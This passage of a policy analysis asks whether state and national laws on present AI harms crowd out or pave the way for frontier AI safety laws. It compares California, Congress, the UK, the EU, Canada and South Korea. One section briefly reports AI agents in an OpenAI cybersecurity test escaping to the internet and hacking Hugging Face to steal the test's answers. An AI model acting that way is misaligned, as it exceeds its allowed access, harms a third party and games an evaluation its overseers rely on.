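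California's emergency office has at least started to attract expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, recommends that the state strengthen its ability to evaluate models and work out how to triage incident reports. It also lists the new jobs of six contributors. One now works at the emergency office, two joined AI companies, two joined a large grant-maker, and one joined a research institute. One of the two at AI companies is Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's panel on frontier AI and is now at Anthropic. The sample is tiny, but a state would want to hire people like these, and five of the six went elsewhere.

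### Action taken so far

No state appears to have collected a penalty under a frontier law. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

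A more serious case followed that summer, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test had got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

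The legislature wrote SB 53 to count only certain harms as incidents, so extra staff would not have changed the official's answer. The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators whose access OpenAI controlled.

Bonta still announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 15. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

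California could bring a case like that without a frontier law. Its unfair competition law bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, according to The Criterion AI, a blog on AI policy. Pennsylvania, which has no frontier law, joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Attorneys general have used general consumer law against deceptive companies for decades, and that experience has so far been at least as useful against frontier developers as any AI statute.

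### Crowding or a standing unit

Bonta filed a lawsuit about three months after announcing an investigation, while his office also had a growing list of other AI laws to enforce. So those laws did not stop him from pursuing a major frontier case. An attorney general can move lawyers to an urgent case, and a cyberattack by hundreds of AI agents was front-page news.

Crowding would more likely affect routine work, such as checking whether each developer follows its published safety plan. Few outsiders would notice if nobody checked, but parents and job applicants complain about chatbots and hiring software, so an office that responds to complaints will tend to put present-harm cases first. This is consistent with Bauer-Kahan's doubt about compliance, though that doubt also has a simpler explanation, which is that SB 53 does not require independent audits.

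Laws on present harms can also help an office enforce a frontier law, if its AI team must reach a minimum size to be effective. Suppose a competent AI unit needs at least four people, because it has to combine lawyers, investigators and engineers. A frontier law that covers a handful of developers might create enough steady work for one of them, and few legislatures would fund the other three positions only in case of a catastrophe. If chatbot and hiring laws supply work for those three, the unit becomes affordable, and an engineer who usually examines chatbot logs can examine a frontier incident when one happens. Both kinds of case may involve the same company, since OpenAI makes both popular chatbots and frontier models.

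California may be moving towards such a unit. According to The Criterion AI, Bonta is building up AI expertise in his office without waiting for a bill to require it. The blog is weak evidence, and an announced unit may only give a few existing lawyers a new title.

Present-harm laws can build a team for frontier enforcement only if legislators fund one. Colorado's two new laws together funded only two days a week of one lawyer's time, for a year. The department will have learned how to specify and publish safety reports from AI companies, which could still help if Colorado later passes a frontier law. But if the lawyer who wrote the rules leaves when the money ends, the department may lose much of that knowledge.

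The attorney general's first annual enforcement report, due in January 2028, should show how many cases the department brought with the staff it had.

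## How national legislatures have handled both subjects

American states together enact more than a hundred AI laws a year. Congress and most national parliaments pass very few, so a law on present harms is more likely to displace a frontier law there. National legislatures are also more likely to combine both subjects in one large bill, because supporters of each may have to wait years for another chance to legislate.

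### Why Congress passed a deepfake law

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated fakes, without their consent, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after the victim asks. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409-2.

Its lead sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In 2026 they were negotiating a broader bill on AI safety, but their talks had stalled by late September, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The two senators had shown they could work together on AI, so something else must explain the different results.

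One reason is that the deepfake law punishes people who post the images and puts no duty on anyone for building a model. It gives platforms a task that many already performed, and large technology companies such as Meta supported it. It also did not override state laws, so it avoided the fight over preemption. Free-speech groups warned that people would abuse the removal process to take down lawful material, but they had few allies in Congress.

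The president also treated deepfakes and advanced AI differently. Melania Trump campaigned for the deepfake law, and her husband promised to sign it. In September 2026 he called the danger from advanced AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Senators tried to pass two AI safety bills that month by the same procedure, unanimous consent, which allows a direct comparison. Unanimous consent takes a few minutes of floor time but fails if a single senator objects. On September 16 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring advanced AI models to have a "kill switch" that the companies would control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software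 that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two weeks later Cruz blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

A crowded calendar can't explain why either bill failed, because each needed only a few minutes and no objections. The deepfake bill passed that way. Paul complained that the kill-switch rule was too broad, and few people could say that about a ban on fake nude images.

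### Child safety: a rival for time or a bargaining chip?

Child-safety bills took much more of Congress's time than the deepfake law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee merged 12 bills into the KIDS Act, which would require new parental controls for games, messaging and AI chatbots. The committee approved it on a party-line vote in March 2026. Its leaders then negotiated a compromise, and the House passed the bill 267-117 on June 29, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The House used a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes but requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes.

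The Senate had its own version, the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a "duty of care" to prevent harms such as eating disorders. After the House vote, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills, including measures on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. This was presumably Cruz's committee, which had planned to take up the subject. Cruz's committee did not vote on his AI safety bill that year.

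Some legislators were also working on both subjects. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on that committee, opposed the House's bill on children and was pressing for independent testing of AI models. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was pushing for the duty of care while he and Josh Hawley sought a vote on a federal programme to test advanced AI.

But nobody involved blamed the bills on children for the lack of a frontier law. Cruz's reason was that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited the short time left and other priorities, which implies that other business was competing with the frontier bill, but he did not single out child safety. Carter (2026) reports in *AI regulation in Congress stalls amid party divisions* that Democrats seemed inclined to wait for the next Congress, in which they hoped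 to have more power. The House then left for a six-week recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Even without the KIDS Act, Congress would have had no agreed text and would have faced a hostile president.

There is better evidence that child safety served as a bargaining chip. Relaying reporting by Axios, Stan (2026) writes in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI laws for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks for websites, and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. Marsha Blackburn was leading the drafting.

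The package offered Blackburn federal versions of the protections for children and musicians that she had defended against the 2025 moratorium. If the deal had gone through on those terms, Congress would have passed present-harm laws in exchange for an override that could also have stopped states from enforcing their frontier laws. Part of the coalition that saved frontier laws in 2025 could therefore be won over with laws on present harms.

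The package did not become law. The compromise on the KIDS Act instead let states pass stricter rules for children. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would also have overridden state AI laws, but in exchange for frontier rules, including a federal power to block unsafe models.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In September, Kennedy predicted that passing an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the session after the election (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). The White House has instead relied on a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed on September 29, which commits them to internal controls and outside auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

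Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) describes the threat of a Trump veto. In the next Congress, Democrats could try to get past that threat by putting frontier rules into a child-safety bill that Trump would find awkward to reject. The White House's opposition to Utah's combined bill suggests this might not work.

### The United Kingdom's postponed bill

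In the United Kingdom, a dispute over a present harm probably helped delay a frontier bill. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim in vaguer words. Ministers were considering a short bill that would have required companies to give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing.

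In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on AI and copyright. Its preferred option would let AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and film-makers objected that this would legalise taking their work. The consultation drew more than 11,000 responses.

The opponents used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about matters such as digital identity and the sharing of public records. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords backed her by 272 votes to 125 in May 2025. The House of Commons removed the amendment, the Lords inserted a new version, and the bill went back and forth until the Lords gave way in June. In exchange, the government had to publish a report on copyright and AI within nine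 months, so the question remained open into 2026.

That same June, the Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session of Parliament, covering both safety and copyright. The short bill on frontier models had become a larger one that depended on settling the bitter dispute over copyright. No such bill had appeared by the end of 2025.

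The copyright dispute did not start the delay, though. In February 2025, before Kidron's main victories, the Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration and to avoid putting off AI companies. Those motives could have been enough to delay the bill without the dispute. The dispute's clearest effect was on the planned bill's contents, since ministers who wanted to postpone frontier rules now had a good reason to wait for a wider law.

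The data bill also addressed another present harm, without such trouble, by making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. A new criminal offence fits easily into a bill on another subject, so the deepfake offence didn't need a separate AI bill. Rules for frontier developers are harder to fit into such a bill, and without them the institute could test models only when companies agreed.

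### The European Union's late addition

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and required disclosure for some others. General-purpose models had no clear place in this scheme because each could be put to many uses.

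National governments began to discuss general-purpose AI within months of the EU AI Act's proposal, but the issue became urgent only after ChatGPT's release. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU "scrambled" to adapt the Act to generative models. The European Parliament added duties for them in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models and proposed codes of conduct instead. For a few weeks, the late addition put the whole law at risk, including its protections for job applicants and borrowers. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after about three days of talks.

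The final law has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models than any US state law does, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

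The EU passed its frontier rules as part of a law on present AI harms. The AI Act was already in its final stages when governments became worried about powerful models, so negotiators could add a chapter on them. The Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. A separate frontier law proposed in 2023 might have taken as long, and by 2025 European leaders were more concerned with cutting regulation. Nobody can know what such a proposal would have achieved.

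In 2026 the EU delayed the older part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk uses, which were due to begin that August. Technical standards were not ready and companies were complaining about the burden, so the EU moved the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The same package banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It left in place the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Commission could fine developers for breaking those duties from August 2026.

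In late 2026, therefore, European developers of powerful models have binding safety duties, while employers that use hiring software do not yet have the duties the Act was first written to impose. The displacement claim predicts the opposite. One likely reason is that, as in Colorado, the rules on uses burden far more businesses than the rules on models.

Combining the two subjects has still had a drawback. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts, especially the copyright chapter, so it was more willing to accept rules on catastrophic risk than rules on a present harm.

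### Canada and South Korea

Canada and South Korea also tried to cover most of AI in one law. Canada's failed and South Korea's passed.

| | EU AI Act | Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Part of a privacy bill, June 2022 | 19 bills merged in 2024 |
| Rules for general-purpose or very large models | Added during negotiations | Proposed as amendments, November 2023 | In the version that passed |
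| Computing threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ operations | None | 10²⁶ operations |
| Outcome | In force in stages since August 2024 | Died in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

The Canadian government put its AI act into Bill C-27, which also contained a new consumer privacy law and a tribunal to hear privacy cases. The AI part regulated "high-impact" systems but left ministers to define them later. Critics complained that Parliament would be approving an almost empty law. In response, François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, proposed amendments in November 2023 that listed the high-impact uses, such as hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose systems.

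The House of Commons industry committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in April 2024. It started with the privacy part and stalled there, partly over the tribunal, so it never reached the AI part. The whole bill lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament in January 2025.

This is the clearest example in any of these legislatures of one subject using up time that another needed, as the order of the committee's work shows. But privacy law held up both the rules on general-purpose models and the rules on hiring software. The AI part of the bill also had serious critics and might have failed even if the committee had started with it. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would not bring the old bill back in the same form.

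South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present voting for it. Much of the law promotes the AI industry by supporting data centers, training and research. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and loans. A short article on safety requires developers of very large systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

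These safety duties became law as part of the broad bill, with almost no opposition. The present-harm rules only partly explain this, since the bill also promised help for industry, which gave members who disliked regulation a reason to vote for it. The duties also required little of Korean companies at first. A government decree later set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and few if any models in the country had used that much computing power when the law took effect.

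Enforcement is mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, compared with $1 million or more under the American state laws. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so no developer should face one before late January 2027.

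## What comparing states and years can show

National legislatures are too few and too different to show how present-harm laws usually affect frontier laws. The 50 American states are easier to compare because they have similar institutions and took up AI at about the same time. States with many present-harm laws should pass frontier laws more often than similar states with few if the normalisation claim is right, and less often if the displacement claim is right.

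### Ten states compared

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, has the closest thing to a count of present-harm laws in every state. Its researchers searched all 50 legislatures' websites for laws enacted from 2016 to 2025 whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Their count therefore includes laws on study groups and training programmes, as well as SB 53 and probably the RAISE Act, and misses laws that describe AI in other words.

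The law firm Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) describes each law, so the laws can be sorted, but it covers only six states and one year. The third column of the table counts the laws on that list that set rules for how people, companies or agencies use AI. It leaves out frontier laws, studies, training, and measures mainly about data centers, data brokers or cybersecurity. One or two laws could be either counted or left out.

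The column on frontier bills relies on IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). The tracker lists active bills and signed laws as of March 3, 2026, so it omits bills that died in 2025.

| State | AI laws, 2016–2025 | Present-harm laws, 2025 | Frontier bill | Frontier law | Party control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 62 | 6 | Yes | 2025 | Democratic |
| Maryland | 28 | – | None listed | No | Democratic |
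| Virginia | 25 | 2 | Yes | No | Democratic |
| Utah | 24 | – | Yes | No | Republican |
| New York | 18 | 2 | Yes | 2025 | Democratic |
| Texas | 17 | 9 | None listed | No | Republican |
| Illinois | 15 | 2 | Yes | 2026 | Democratic |
| Colorado | 11 | 1 | None listed | No | Democratic |
| Massachusetts | 11 | – | Yes | Not so far | Democratic |
| Michigan | 9 | – | Yes | Not so far | Divided |

States that pass more AI laws are also more likely to consider or pass laws on frontier models. The three states with frontier laws rank first, fifth and seventh of the 50 by total AI laws. The chance that three states picked at random would all be in the top seven is one in 560. The 11 states with a frontier bill or law on IAPP's list have a median of 11 AI laws, compared with 5 for the other 39.

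This looks like normalisation, but the individual states fit it less well. Maryland, Virginia and Utah have each enacted more AI laws than New York or Illinois, and none has a frontier law. Texas enacted more present-harm laws in 2025 than any other state on Steptoe's list, and IAPP lists no frontier bill there, which could suggest displacement. But Colorado enacted only one present-harm law that year, and IAPP lists no frontier bill there either.

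The counts in the 2025 column also depend on the source. Steptoe lists three New York laws for that year, while Stanford HAI counts ten, so a difference of a few laws between states means little.

### Why the pattern proves little

Large states may pass more laws of every kind. They have more legislators who can specialise, more expert staff, and markets too big for AI developers to leave. In 2026 Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in 16 states. Only the three most populous, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier laws. When the 16 are ranked by number of AI laws, those three come first, fourth and fifth. Among Democratic states, population therefore predicts which ones have frontier laws better than the number of AI laws does.

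Party control also matters much more for frontier laws than for other AI laws. According to Brennen, 69 percent of the states under full Democratic control and 61 percent of those under full Republican control had enacted at least one AI law in 2026 by July 1. Yet no Republican-controlled state has enacted a frontier law, so experience with regulating AI is not enough by itself to produce one.

Having the AI industry nearby could also lead a state to pass both kinds of law. Engine describes California and New York as "the states most central to AI development". Legislators there meet people who build the models, as Wiener did before he wrote SB 1047, and they also hear more about deepfakes and chatbots. This explanation fits California best and Washington state less well. Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in Washington, and the state has enacted 12 AI laws, but IAPP lists no frontier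 bill there.

Long legislative sessions may also help, but Massachusetts and Michigan have them too and so far have no frontier law. No single cause has to explain everything, since California has all of them and New York has them to a lesser degree. That leaves little for the number of earlier AI laws to explain.

ChatGPT could have prompted legislators to write both deepfake laws and frontier laws, with neither kind affecting the other. A similar problem arises with some critics' argument that talk of existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably bad) feeds hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then led to more worry about existential risk.

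The states also copy one another. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois drew on both, so the three frontier laws are closer to one independent case than to three. Statisticians call this Galton's problem. If two societies borrowed a custom from a third, the three together provide only one piece of evidence about its causes.

Even without copying, there are too few frontier laws for a statistical test. Suppose a state with many present-harm laws had a 20 percent chance of passing a frontier law in any year, and a state with few had a 10 percent chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent level, a researcher would need about 200 state-years from each group, or eight years of data from all 50 states. The actual rate is lower than either, at 3 percent per state per year (three laws across 50 states in 2025 and 2026).

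### How frontier bills did in crowded years

Comparing types of bill within one year avoids some of these problems, since all the bills face the same political climate. MultiState (2025) counted only 12 frontier bills in 2025, across nine states, and two of them (17 percent) became law. Gluck and colleagues used a narrower list and found fewer. About 20 percent of the 320 deepfake bills MultiState counted became law, as did none of the 33 broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's law.

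Frontier bills therefore did almost as well as deepfake bills in what was then the busiest year for state AI legislation. If bills on present harms strongly displaced frontier bills, the gap should have been larger, but 12 bills are too few to be sure.

MultiState expected the broad consumer bills to dominate 2025. It also predicted that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would make it politically easier for Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act. If the signature did help, then one state's frontier law helped another's, and present-harm laws need not have played any part.

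Another explanation for 2025 is the push for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Brennen and colleagues think "kick-started" strong AI bills in several Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. But that bill was already before New York's legislature when the House of Representatives passed the moratorium that May, so the push can better explain why the bill succeeded than why it was introduced.

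Illinois had an even more lopsided session in 2026. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists 14 Illinois proposals on matters such as chatbots, surveillance pricing, labels for AI content and product liability. All 14 failed, including those on companion chatbots. Of five proposals on frontier models, four failed and the fifth, SB 315, became law.

Illinois legislators passed a frontier law, SB 315, in a session crowded with present-harm bills, and most of the bills that failed were present-harm bills. This is evidence against strong displacement, at least in Illinois. It doesn't support normalisation much either, because legislators voted for SB 315 without passing the chatbot bills that were supposed to make a frontier law more likely, though they had passed other AI laws in earlier years. The tracker covers only a selection of bills, and SB 315 had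 the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, an advantage that few of the other bills are likely to have had.

### The Mythos announcement

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking ability persuaded Representative Trahan to back a federal frontier bill. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate afterwards, most visibly in the Trump administration. The White House had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI, but it then ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models before release for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, an Anthropic model of the same class, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use.

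Such a shock could help frontier bills whatever a state had done about chatbots. It also makes years harder to compare, because Mythos came in the middle of the relevant events. States passed a wave of chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, and frontier bills advanced in Illinois and Massachusetts between May and July. That order suggests normalisation, but Mythos could also explain why the frontier bills advanced.

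Mythos can explain only part of the states' frontier legislation, because some of it came earlier. IAPP's *The new frontier* records that California and New York had frontier laws by December 2025 and that New York amended its law in March. IAPP's March tracker already listed frontier bills in nine other states. Even the audits in Illinois's law were not a response to Mythos, since earlier Illinois bills had proposed them. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan reported the audit proposal in one of those bills.

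Mythos may still have won votes for frontier bills. Utah's House set its frontier bill aside in March, and Virginia's regular session ended that month without a frontier law. After April, Illinois passed SB 315 and the Massachusetts Senate approved frontier rules. But the legislatures that finished early were mostly Republican, so comparing bills before and after April largely means comparing Republican states with Democratic ones. Virginia is the exception, but one state is too few to separate the effect of Mythos from that of party.

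MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI also had a "sudden change of heart" that spring and backed the Illinois bill. OpenAI had come to see the shared text of the state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". With that plan, it would have wanted Illinois to match California even without Mythos.

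Massachusetts is the main test still under way. On July 24 its Senate added frontier rules to a $575 million borrowing package for economic development, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules would require yearly audits and independent tests of the most capable models. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, calls the proposed safeguards the most stringent of any state's. The package would also require businesses to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Separate Massachusetts bills to require this had failed.

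The House had passed its version 148-2 without any frontier rules. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). It will lapse if they don't finish by January 5, and one House negotiator has warned that legislators may not complete all 12 bills now in such talks. The Senate's package also includes a disputed change to a tax rebate that voters approved. If the frontier rules fail, the cause may be the tax dispute rather than chatbots or doubts about the rules themselves.

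### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

The best experiments on distraction come from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

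Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that only the content would differ among the three sets. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

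The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 count as significant by convention.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
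| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

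Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, as Myers West complains. They did not test the reverse, which is the displacement claim about bills, that a focus on present harms draws attention away from catastrophic risk. But their experiments included a group that read headlines about immediate risks, and the data are public, so a researcher could check whether those headlines reduced concern about existential risk.

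Legislators also have to choose between dangers, whereas a survey participant can rate every one a nine out of ten. A Colorado legislator may have only one bill left to introduce, and a committee chair only one hearing slot. A review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

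A version for legislators would have to make them choose between bills. Researchers could ask state legislators or their staff to pick three bills for a hearing from a list of eight that includes one frontier bill. A random half would first read that their chamber had just passed a chatbot law. If that half chose the frontier bill less often than the other half, the result would support displacement; if they chose it more often, it would support normalisation. Legislators rarely answer surveys, and a hypothetical hearing takes up none of their time, but the experiment would at least test how passing a law on present harms affects legislators' support for a frontier bill.

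### Studies that could find an effect

Researchers can't assign AI laws to states at random, so they need changes that happened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as California's lower cap on bills per member. A study could compare how the share of AI bills that dealt with frontier models changed in California and in states whose caps stayed the same. If a tight cap makes frontier bills compete with bills on present harms, California's frontier share should fall relative to the others. But with about a dozen frontier bills a year nationwide, the loss of one in California would look like chance. Records of the proposals that members' offices turned down would be more informative, because they would show which bills the offices chose over frontier proposals.

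Massachusetts lets researchers study a change in the time available to pass bills rather than in the number of bills. Its legislature used to stop formal votes at the end of July in the second year of a session. Healy (2026) reports in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules allow later votes on bills that come out of negotiations between the chambers. If difficult provisions fail for lack of time, more of them should survive under the new rules. A researcher could test this on contested provisions of every kind, which would give far more cases than AI provisions alone.

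Legislative calendars offer another comparison. Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota missed the 2026 wave of chatbot bills because they meet only in odd-numbered years, a schedule they chose long before anyone was writing AI bills. When frontier bills come up in 2027, their legislators will lack the experience of legislators in Idaho, which already has a chatbot law. Normalisation predicts that frontier bills will get further in Idaho than in Montana. If neither state passes one, researchers could still compare committee votes and the number of cosponsors.

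North Carolina and Oregon meet every year but have shorter sessions in even-numbered years. If limited time holds back frontier bills, they should make up a smaller share of the AI bills that get hearings in the short sessions. But even-numbered years are also election years, when legislators may prefer popular bills anyway. A study would also need to look at other complex bills to separate the effect of shorter sessions from the effect of elections.

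Close votes come nearer to random assignment. Utah's companion-chatbot bill fell three votes short in the Senate and could have become law if the mood that day had been slightly different. With enough chatbot bills that barely passed or barely failed, researchers could compare how frontier bills later fared in the two groups of states. Most AI bills that reach a vote pass easily, so it may take years to collect enough close votes.

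Following legislators over time would provide many more observations than following states. A researcher could record every member's votes, cosponsored bills and committee seats, starting before ChatGPT's release, then check whether members became more likely to cosponsor a frontier bill after working on a present-harm law. An interest in AI could still explain why a member did both. Term limits help with this problem because they remove experienced legislators on a fixed date, whether or not they care about AI. If frontier bills fare worse in a chamber after term limits remove the member who wrote most of its chatbot laws, that member's experience probably mattered.

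Software could also trace borrowed text across thousands of bills. The usual method is to break each bill into overlapping runs of, say, ten words, discard the runs that appear in statutes of every kind, and look for the rest in earlier bills. Researchers could test the software on known cases: it should match Massachusetts's S 2630 to SB 53, and Michigan's HB 4668 more closely to the original RAISE Act than to the amended one. Then they could measure how much of each frontier bill, including the failed ones, comes from present-harm laws in the same state. Even if the share were small, those laws might still have won frontier bills some votes.
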